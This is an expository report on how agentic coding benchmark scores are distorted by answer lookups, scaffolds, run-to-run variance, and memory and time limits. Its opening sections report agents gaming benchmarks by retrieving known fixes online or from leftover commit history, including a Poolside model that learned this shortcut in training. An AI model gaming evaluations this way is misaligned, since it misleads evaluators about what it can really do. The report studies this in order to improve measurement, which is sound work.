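Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how much this raises scores. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and a model called Composer. In the restricted test, agents had no later version history and could go online only to download software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

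The often-repeated claim that some GPT models lost only 1 point comes from Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), a summary by a company that sells code-review software. It gives that figure for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on Pro, and 6.6 points as the largest fall for any GPT model. Jain also describes the GPT models' falls as generally smaller, and lists results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set of 300 tasks in languages other than Python:

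| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Restricting access moves Composer 2.5 from second place to last among these five models and Claude Opus 4.6 from last to second, although the gaps among the lower four are small for 300 tasks.

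Jain also had an AI auditor read all 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts on Pro. It judged that the agent had looked up the fix in 63% of the successful ones, or about 55 of the 87.1 points. The score fell by only 14 points when Jain closed off access, so Opus 4.8 could probably solve around three quarters of the tasks where it looked up the fix without doing so. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. Anthropic's own score for the model on Pro, 69.2%, is close to Cursor's restricted result, which suggests that lookups did little to raise Anthropic's score.

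How often agents look up fixes depends on both the model and the test conditions. Before Liu and Han cut off internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) describes another review, in which the data company Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had used leftover history in more than 12% of attempts on Pro. Jain noticed more lookups when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. No standard correction can therefore convert a score with open access into one without it.

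Agents with no internet access can still score higher if the repository's later commit history is available to them. Zheng and colleagues blocked internet access for all agents and tested eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual with and without that history. No model scored higher without it. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8 points, and Kimi 2.6's fell by 5.

Agents can also learn the shortcut in training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a model at the AI company Poolside whose score on Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The model had learned to search the leftover history for the answer. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used let agents look up answers in some way, so the company removed the history before producing its published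 scores.

Benchmark makers have responded differently to agents that look up existing solutions. SWE-bench now removes later history from its environments. Terminal-Bench 2.0 allows internet access but gives no credit for solutions found online, and it requires a full record of every successful attempt. Agents can then still do legitimate research, but someone has to check the records and decide what counts as copying. Looking up a known fix is sensible in real work, but a score on a benchmark that rewards it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

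### A common scaffold or each model's own

Evaluators disagree about whether to test every model in the same scaffold. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models, because adapting the scaffold to each model can turn into tuning it for the benchmark. It recommends leading products, such as Claude Code, for measuring the most that current AI can do.

A common scaffold does not remove the scaffold's influence entirely. A score can be divided into three parts:

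score = model's general level + scaffold's general effect + fit between the two

Using one scaffold cancels the second part in a comparison between models, but not the third. On 63 tasks from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues found:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
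| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |
| Developer's own | 49.2% | 55.6% | −6.3 |

Each of the first four rows compares the models in the same scaffold, but the higher-scoring model differs between rows. Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks and could easily be chance, since Li and colleagues ran each pairing of model and scaffold once. The 38-point change between OpenHands and PI is about three standard errors, so how well a model fits the scaffold probably does affect its score. With each model in its highest-scoring scaffold, GPT-6 Astra leads by 3.2 points.

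The order of models is sometimes more stable than their scores. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 research tasks, with three attempts at each. The models ranked in the same order whether they all used Claude Code, all used OpenCode, or each used its developer's scaffold.

Supporters of developers' own scaffolds can point out that people use these products, and that a developer may train its model to work with its own tools. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points in another. Testing in a common scaffold would count that loss against the model even if no customer ever experienced it. The Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index therefore ranks combinations of model and scaffold. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports index scores of 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 65 for GPT-5.5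 in Codex, and 63 for Composer 2.5 in Cursor's own scaffold. The ranking helps buyers, but it can't separate Claude's contribution to the 2-point lead from Claude Code's.

A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of three benchmarks, while Codex was never the best for GPT. *Harness-Bench* (2026), however, cites an earlier benchmark, AgencyBench, on which proprietary models did best in their developers' scaffolds.

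Testing a model both ways shows how much the choice matters. CAIS did this for three GPT models on SWE-bench Pro:

| Model (extra-high effort) | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The full model leads the smallest by 13.1 points in Terminus-2, the common scaffold, but by only 2.6 points in Codex. Someone choosing a model for Codex from the Terminus-2 scores alone would greatly overestimate the benefit of the full model.

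## Variation between repeated runs of the same agent, 2025 to 2026

An agent's score changes between runs even when its scaffold, settings and tasks stay the same, yet many published scores come from a single run. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 agents on 107 planning and scheduling problems and ran 13 of the agents only once.

### Ten runs of each agent

In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published the largest controlled study of this variation. They tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds. The first, nano-agent, is a minimal scaffold they wrote themselves so that no model could have trained on it. The second, R2E-Gym, had been used to train DeepSWE-preview.

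They tested each pairing at the temperature recommended for the model and again at temperature 0. That makes 12 setups, and ten runs of each on all 500 tasks come to 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average solve rate, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses:

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
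| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature, a difference of 25 tasks.

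These ranges are wider than the usual difference between two runs because the gap between best and worst grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of ten runs are about 4.6 points apart on average, while two runs typically differ by about 2. Reporting only the best of the ten would overstate the agent's average score by about 2.3 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing a run this way and notes that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not universal. Other benchmarks and models need their own measurements.

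In some cases, chance affected scores much less than the scaffold did. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, a gap far larger than any difference between its repeated runs.

### How two attempts drift apart

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. For an agent, that text includes the output of its own commands. One different token can lead to a different command, and the output of that command then influences everything the agent does next.

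Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts token by token and found that they typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, the median first difference was at the fifth token.

One example is a Django task about Paginator, a class that splits a long list into pages. The agent has to add a method that lets a program loop over the pages directly. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

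On the first attempt, the agent correctly guessed the path `django/core/paginator.py` and searched only that file. It then inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and failed. On the second attempt, it searched the whole `django/core/` directory, examined the code more carefully, found the right place and passed.

The example shows how the attempts diverged, but it doesn't prove that the wording at token 94 caused the failure. The model could also have misplaced the method after the wider search. Testing the effect of the wording would require restarting the agent many times from each version of that sentence and comparing the success rates.

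Other evidence suggests that it is hard to predict from an attempt's early steps whether it will succeed. Srinivasan and colleagues took pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, and tried to identify the successful one from the first 20,000 tokens of each. One method used counts of actions such as edits and test runs, and the other used a small language model trained for the purpose. Both were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. With the first 60,000 tokens, the counts were right only 56% of the time in the setting the researchers studied most closely. There may be early signs that these methods missed, but they would be hard to find.

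It is difficult to save money by abandoning unlucky attempts. In a simulation with a limit of 75,000 tokens, SWE-agent with a Qwen3.5 model solved 28.7% of tasks when every attempt continued, but 20.7% when the half of attempts that looked weakest at 20,000 tokens restarted.

### Why temperature 0 does not help

The two Paginator attempts diverged even though both ran at temperature 0. At that setting, a model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt should always produce the same attempt.

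Repeated runs can differ partly because computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of additions inside a graphics processor can depend on how the software divides the work and how many other requests the processor is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher. Tools and timing in the agent's environment can also make runs differ.

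Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference between runs but didn't prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of that difference moved from token 5 to token 56. The standard deviation between runs rose in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold and didn't fall in any. The rises could be due to chance, since ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

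Setting the temperature to 0, which an evaluator might do to get repeatable results, did not make them any more repeatable. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11.0 points in nano-agent and 15.2 points in R2E-Gym.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, compares two sets of first attempts at temperature 0 under identical conditions. Between the two sets, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail with the model M2.7, as did 104 of 820 (12.7%) with GLM-5. The score for one small project fell from 60% to 25%.

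### At least one success or success every time

Evaluators who run each task several times can report pass@*k* and pass^*k* as well as the average solve rate. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. Both equal the solve rate when *k* = 1.

Suppose an agent makes *m* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed. The standard estimates consider every possible way to choose *k* of the *m* attempts:

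pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*, and the benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. If an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 attempts, any five of those attempts must include a success, so pass@5 is 100%. Only 6 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so pass^5 is 2.4%. Raising the observed rate of 60% to the fifth power would give 7.8%. This method overestimates pass^5 on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the estimate more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

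Bjarnason and colleagues report these results for two of their agents:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Pass@5 is useful to someone who can run five attempts and recognize a correct one. Benchmarks use hidden tests to identify correct attempts. A developer without such tests has to review five patches and may pick a wrong one, so pass@5 is an upper limit on what retrying can achieve. Pass^5 is the better guide for an agent that works unsupervised or takes actions that are hard to undo, such as issuing refunds.

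The study's summary gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 differ by 37.4 points. In the body of the paper, 24.9 points is the largest gain from one attempt to five, achieved by Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym. This description fits the other figures.

### Stable tasks and unstable ones

DeepSWE-preview's chance of success also differs greatly between tasks. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve about 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% in all five. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% in all five, which means that it solves some tasks almost always and others almost never.

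The intraclass correlation measures this pattern. It uses the two parts of the variance from Miller's method, *B* for differences between tasks and *W* for differences between attempts at the same task:

intraclass correlation = *B*/(*B* + *W*)

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for agents. The ICC is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from chance. A value of 1 means that every attempt at a task has the same result. At 0, the tasks don't differ in difficulty, and all the variation comes from chance. Following a convention from medical research, they call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.50 poor.

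Across 147,002 attempts, Srinivasan and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.82 between attempts at the same task in four combinations of model and scaffold. The correlation is *B*/(*B* + *W*), where *B* is the variance between tasks and *W* is the variance between attempts at the same task. For pass-or-fail results, *B* + *W* equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall solve rate, and two attempts at the same task disagree with probability 2*W*. At a correlation of 0.71, they disagree on at most 14.5% of tasks. Tasks that no agent can solve raise the correlation because every attempt at them fails.

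Results can be much less stable on other tasks. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 16 programming scenarios, each with two simulated users, one neutral and one impolite. The model passed the objective checks in every run for 15 of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, in no run for one, and in only some runs for the other 16. Their counts give an intraclass correlation of about 0.37. They chose a mid-range model to expose such variation, so a stronger model would probably be more stable.

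Their overall quality index hardly moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. It averages the pass rate with five ratings from a judging model, and those ratings varied less. The pass rate itself is much noisier. The standard deviation between runs is

*σ* = √(*W*/*n*)

for *n* tasks, which comes to about 6 points for these 32 combinations. If two runs disagree on 12% of tasks, *W* is 0.06, and the standard deviation is 1.1 points for 500 tasks but 2.4 for the 107 in *ORAgentBench*. There, Kimi K2.6 passed 27.1% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 26.2% in one run each, a difference of one task.

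In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks and sorted the results into pass, partial and fail. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks changed category between runs.

A high intraclass correlation doesn't mean that an agent is consistent. On the hardest questions in GAIA, Mustahsan and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, and they concluded that GPT-5 was more reliable. But GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of these questions, so two of its attempts usually agreed because both failed. By the formulas above, two attempts disagreed on about 9% of the questions for GPT-4o and about 18% for GPT-5, which had a solve rate of 44.2%. The correlation measures how well a test separates hard tasks from easy ones for a given agent. *W* and pass^*k* are better guides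 to how often the result will change.

### How many runs a comparison needs

If single runs have a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *n* runs has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. The difference between two agents' average scores, with *n* runs each, has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*).

For an 80% chance of clearing the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the true gap *δ* has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

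*δ* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2*σ*²(1.96 + 0.84)²/*δ*²

The table uses the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues observed:

| Standard deviation | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
| 1.5 points | 36 runs | 9 runs | 2 runs |
| 1.8 points | 51 runs | 13 runs | 3 runs |

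The numbers in the table are runs per agent. At the median, detecting a 1-point gap takes 18,000 attempts by each agent. At the price on Princeton's leaderboard for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, that would cost about $167,000 per agent. The smallest numbers in the table are also too low in practice, because they are correct only if the evaluator already knows *σ*, and an evaluator can't estimate *σ* from one run.

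Even 36 runs would show only that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, because the formula has no term for the choice of tasks.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra five times each on 100 programming tasks that engineers wrote for the benchmark. With partial credit, Claude scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The margins of error from run-to-run variation were 1.9 and 1.5 points, which combine to about 2.4 points for the difference between the models, so Claude's 3.6-point lead is probably real on these tasks. Allowing for the choice of tasks as well widens the plausible range for the lead to between −1.4 and 9.7 points, so either model could be better on similar work.

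### Repeated runs of newer models

None of the agents in the 60,000-attempt study averaged above 64% on Verified. Leading models in 2026 score above 95%, which leaves little room for variation between runs. At 96%, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed about 0.9 points, even if the agent is equally likely to solve every task. Harder benchmarks are therefore better for measuring how consistent these models are.

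*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found that the frontier models it tested were very consistent across repeated runs. Each model attempted 467 tasks five times each, and the tasks required long sequences of calls to software services. The frontier models' scores fell by 1.8 to 3.8 points from pass^1 (the average success rate on a single attempt) to pass^5 (the share of tasks solved on all five attempts), while the small model GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 26.3 points.

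In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found much larger drops. Their 507 tasks involve customer service and office support, such as changing a booking or an insurance claim, and each model made 20 attempts at every task:

| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

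Claude's lead over Kimi grows from 9 points for success on one attempt to 30 points for success on all 20. Qwen solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but few of them reliably. Requiring 20 successes in a row is stricter than requiring five, which explains part of the difference from *APIFlow-Bench*. Some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated user the agents deal with, whose replies can vary between attempts.

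The gap between pass@*k* and pass^*k* can widen even as models become more reliable. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives each agent three attempts. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, pass^3 rose from 70.8% to 75.2%, but pass@3 rose more, from 80.8% to 91.3%, so the gap grew from 10.0 to 16.1 points. GPT and GLM models showed the same pattern.

Stability can also differ between models from the same developer. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications that change over ten requests, reports three full runs of several closed models. The standard deviation of the average grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but the 0.001 gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is too small to rank them.

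Ranking models by consistency usually gives a similar order to ranking them by one attempt. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for building games, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The leading models can still change places. These are the results for full credit on the 100 tasks of Vrdoljak and colleagues:

| Model | Average of five runs | At least one run | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
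| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 25% | 1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is better for a user who can check several attempts, and GPT-6 Astra is better for one who needs the same result every time. The lead in the last column is only six tasks and could be due to chance. But GPT-6 Astra's partial-credit scores also varied about half as much between attempts at the same task, which makes its greater consistency more believable.

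Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded runs that reached the limit on steps or output length and ran them again. The discarded runs included 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most users would count running out of steps as a failure, so these two models are probably less reliable in practice than their scores suggest.

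## Memory, processors and time limits, 2026

An agent can fail a benchmark task because of the machine it runs on. Anthropic noticed this when its own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to do the work. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traced the mismatch to how the cluster enforced memory limits.

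*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a set of 89 tasks, each requiring an agent to complete a whole job from the command line, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and number of processor cores.

### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

The agent works in a container, an isolated environment that shares a physical machine with others. The software that runs containers reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each one in advance, and shuts a container down if its memory use reaches a separate kill limit. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended figure for both.

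Suppose that figure is 4 GB, and the agent's program needs 3.5 GB most of the time but briefly needs 4.2 GB while it unpacks a file. If the kill limit is 12 GB, the program uses spare memory and keeps running, but if the limit is 4 GB, the container is killed and the attempt ends. The official leaderboard ran on a more lenient service that allowed such spikes.

To measure the effect, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's specification to no cap at all. It published results for three of them. The solve rate for the middle setting below is approximate, since Anthropic gives only the later rise (almost 4 points) and the total:

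| Kill limit | Infrastructure errors | Solve rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing memory to as much as three times the specification mainly prevented crashes. It kept 3.7% of attempts from crashing, but most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Anthropic concludes that extra memory in this range makes the benchmark more stable without making it easier.

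The evidence that extra memory doesn't make the tasks easier is weak. The solve rate rose by 2 points, and a difference this large would occur by chance 40% of the time if extra memory had no effect. That implies a standard error of about 2.4 points and a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 7 points, so a real gain of several points is quite possible.

Above three times the specification, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the solve rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt that avoided an infrastructure error had succeeded, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the gain to approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

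The task bn-fit-modify, for example, involves fitting a Bayesian network (a model of how several variables depend on each other). Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the task. Other models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. The tight limit favors the second group, although both approaches are valid and many programmers would choose the first.

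Anthropic's other models showed an effect in the same direction, though its size varied. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models. It also tried 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten attempts each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this gain. If two attempts at the same task disagree 12% of the time, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so the gain is barely distinguishable from chance. A smaller effect makes sense because fixing a bug in a Python library rarely takes much memory.

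### Running out of time

Anthropic's staff also noticed that solve rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model's API responds more slowly when it is busy. Anthropic hasn't measured this effect, but it is plausible on a benchmark with time limits, because an agent that waits longer for each response gets fewer steps.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers treat time as part of a task's difficulty. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a score for its agent OB-1 that seemed to put it first on the leaderboard. OpenBlock Labs had given every task 30 minutes, while most tasks had a limit of five minutes. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for three, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). The maintainers took the score down, comparing the change to giving one student more time in an exam. OB-1 then ran again with the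 correct limits and still came first.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's scaffold, Gemini CLI, to 68% in Claude Code. When time runs out, the grader still tests whatever the agent has left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed.

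Allowing up to 32 times the standard time limit shrank the differences between scaffolds. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and most of that gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap fell from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed, which would still matter to a user in a hurry but is weak evidence of which tasks the model can eventually solve.

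In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found that removing memory and time limits together raised solve rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by roughly 5% to 10%. Most developers publish scores obtained within the limits, but the published scores for Alibaba's Qwen models come from runs without them, so comparing the two directly favors Qwen.

### How the order of models changes with the limit

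*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on time. The benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and forecasting storm surges. Agents get 4 to 18 hours per task, with a median of 8. They can test their work on the cases provided, but the grader also uses hidden cases.

Each task's score runs from 0%, the quality of the starting solution, to 100%, which is an exact answer on some tasks and an estimate of what is achievable on others. Because there is no pass mark and an agent can nearly always improve its work a little more, it has to decide when to stop.

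Cole and colleagues ran six models at eight time limits, from 1/128 of the normal limit to the full one, and told the agent each time how long it had. For an eight-hour task, the shortest limit is less than four minutes. The scores average four attempts per task, or eight at the full limit:

| Share of normal limit | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
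|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 8.1% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 1/64 | 4.9% | 4.2% | 11.1% | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 1/32 | 9.0% | 4.9% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| 1/16 | 14.3% | 9.5% | 21.1% | 17.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 1/8 | 22.1% | 14.4% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| 1/4 | 34.1% | 21.4% | 32.3% | 32.1% | 8.7% | 6.4% |
| 1/2 | 43.5% | 31.6% | 38.6% | 37.2% | 9.6% | 9.2% |
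| Full | 54.6% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 41.2% | 12.4% | 11.8% |

The models' ranking depends on the time limit, and the published leaderboard could have used any of the limits compared here. At an eighth of the full time limit, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. At a quarter, they are about level, and at the full limit Fable leads by 10.4 points (95% interval 3.7 to 17.1). Claude Opus 5.5 is 12 points behind GPT-6.1 Sol at an eighth of the limit and level with it at the full limit.

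The two GPT models keep working until time runs out under almost any limit. Fable 5.2 stops by itself after 82% to 88% of whatever time it has, and Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%. The Claude models also gain more from long runs. Going from half the limit to the full one adds 11.1 points for Fable and 10.0 for Opus, compared with 5.6 for Astra and 4.0 for Sol.

At the shorter time limits, a typical GPT run spent 93% to 99% of its time waiting for the model to respond, while the Claude models spent much of theirs waiting for commands to finish. The GPT models would therefore probably lose more working time to a slow API, and the Claude models to a slow processor.

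A time limit can affect even an agent that never reaches it. On the aircraft task, Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher with an eight-hour limit than with a four-hour limit (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7), although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The task allows twelve test flights, and Opus typically used the last one after 79 minutes with the eight-hour limit, compared with 51 minutes with the four-hour limit. Raising the limit to sixteen hours added another 10.8 points. GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours and scored about the same whether the limit was eight hours or sixteen.

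Agents may pace themselves to fit a time limit, which makes it harder to show that the limit is generous enough. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour cap, and these averaged 20.7, compared with 33.2 for the rest. If they had scored as well as the rest, the overall average would have risen by only about half a point. That estimate leaves out any effect on agents that finished early to stay within five hours.

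With only 26 tasks, the OWE-Bench rankings have wide margins of error. Cole and colleagues also used Astra, Sol, Opus 5.5 and the older Claude Fable 5.1 to find and reject tasks on which leading models already did well. Fable 5.2 wasn't among the four, so this selection may have lowered its rivals' scores at the full limit more than its own. The selection can't fully explain the change in order, because Opus 5.5 was among the four and still gained heavily from longer runs. The tests of longer limits covered only two tasks for Opus and one for GLM-5.3, so other models and tasks may behave differently.

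### Leads of less than three points

Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 percentage points unless both agents ran under documented, matching conditions. The figure comes from its Terminal-Bench experiment, where scores varied by just under 2 points across the moderate memory settings. Ordinary sampling error, Anthropic adds, accounts for another 1 to 2 points. Anthropic gives no formula for the threshold, but the two amounts add up to about 3 or 4 points.

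Developers often run the same benchmark under different conditions. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* states that the company gave every Terminal-Bench 2.0 task 32 processor cores and 48 GB of memory, regardless of the resources the task specified. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic guaranteed each task its specified resources and set the kill limit at three times that amount, according to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

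The advice is sound as a warning, but 3 points is too low a threshold. The Claude Mythos Preview score comes from five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. With that many attempts, the simple 95% interval for an agent that solves 60% of them is about plus or minus 4.6 points, so a 3-point lead could be due to chance even on identical machines. A 5-point lead is also unreliable if one agent had unlimited memory and the other had strict limits.

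The 3-point figure doesn't apply to other benchmarks or other resources. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by about half that amount. On OWE-Bench, halving the time limit lowered the four leading models' scores by between 4 and 11 points. Each benchmark needs its own calibration. Anthropic proposes running the same agent with the kill limit at the guaranteed allocation and again with a higher limit, then choosing a higher limit that keeps the score within noise of the score at the lower one. Terminal-Bench 4.0's maintainers have since recalibrated its tasks with this method and given every task eight hours.

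The method is flawed because small experiments pass more easily than large ones. With few attempts, the noise is so large that almost any two settings will seem equivalent. As with comparisons between models, evaluators should set the largest acceptable difference in advance. If that limit were 2 points, Anthropic's own comparison of strict enforcement with three times the specification would fail, because its interval is much wider.

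### When a limit is a defect

A resource limit is clearly a defect if a correct solution can't run reliably within it. Buchanan and colleagues' "feasibility floor" rule therefore requires both the reference solution and the tests to run reliably within the limit. If either doesn't, the maintainers raise the limit to at least 1.5 times what the solution and tests need. Otherwise, they keep it as close as possible to what the task's author chose.

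The rule is easy to check, but it ensures enough resources only for solutions that resemble the reference. If the reference solution to bn-fit-modify used little memory, the rule would allow a memory limit too low for any agent that installs the usual packages. Terminal-Bench (2026) used a broader test to identify eight tasks with too few resources, considering successful approaches by leading models as well as the reference solution.

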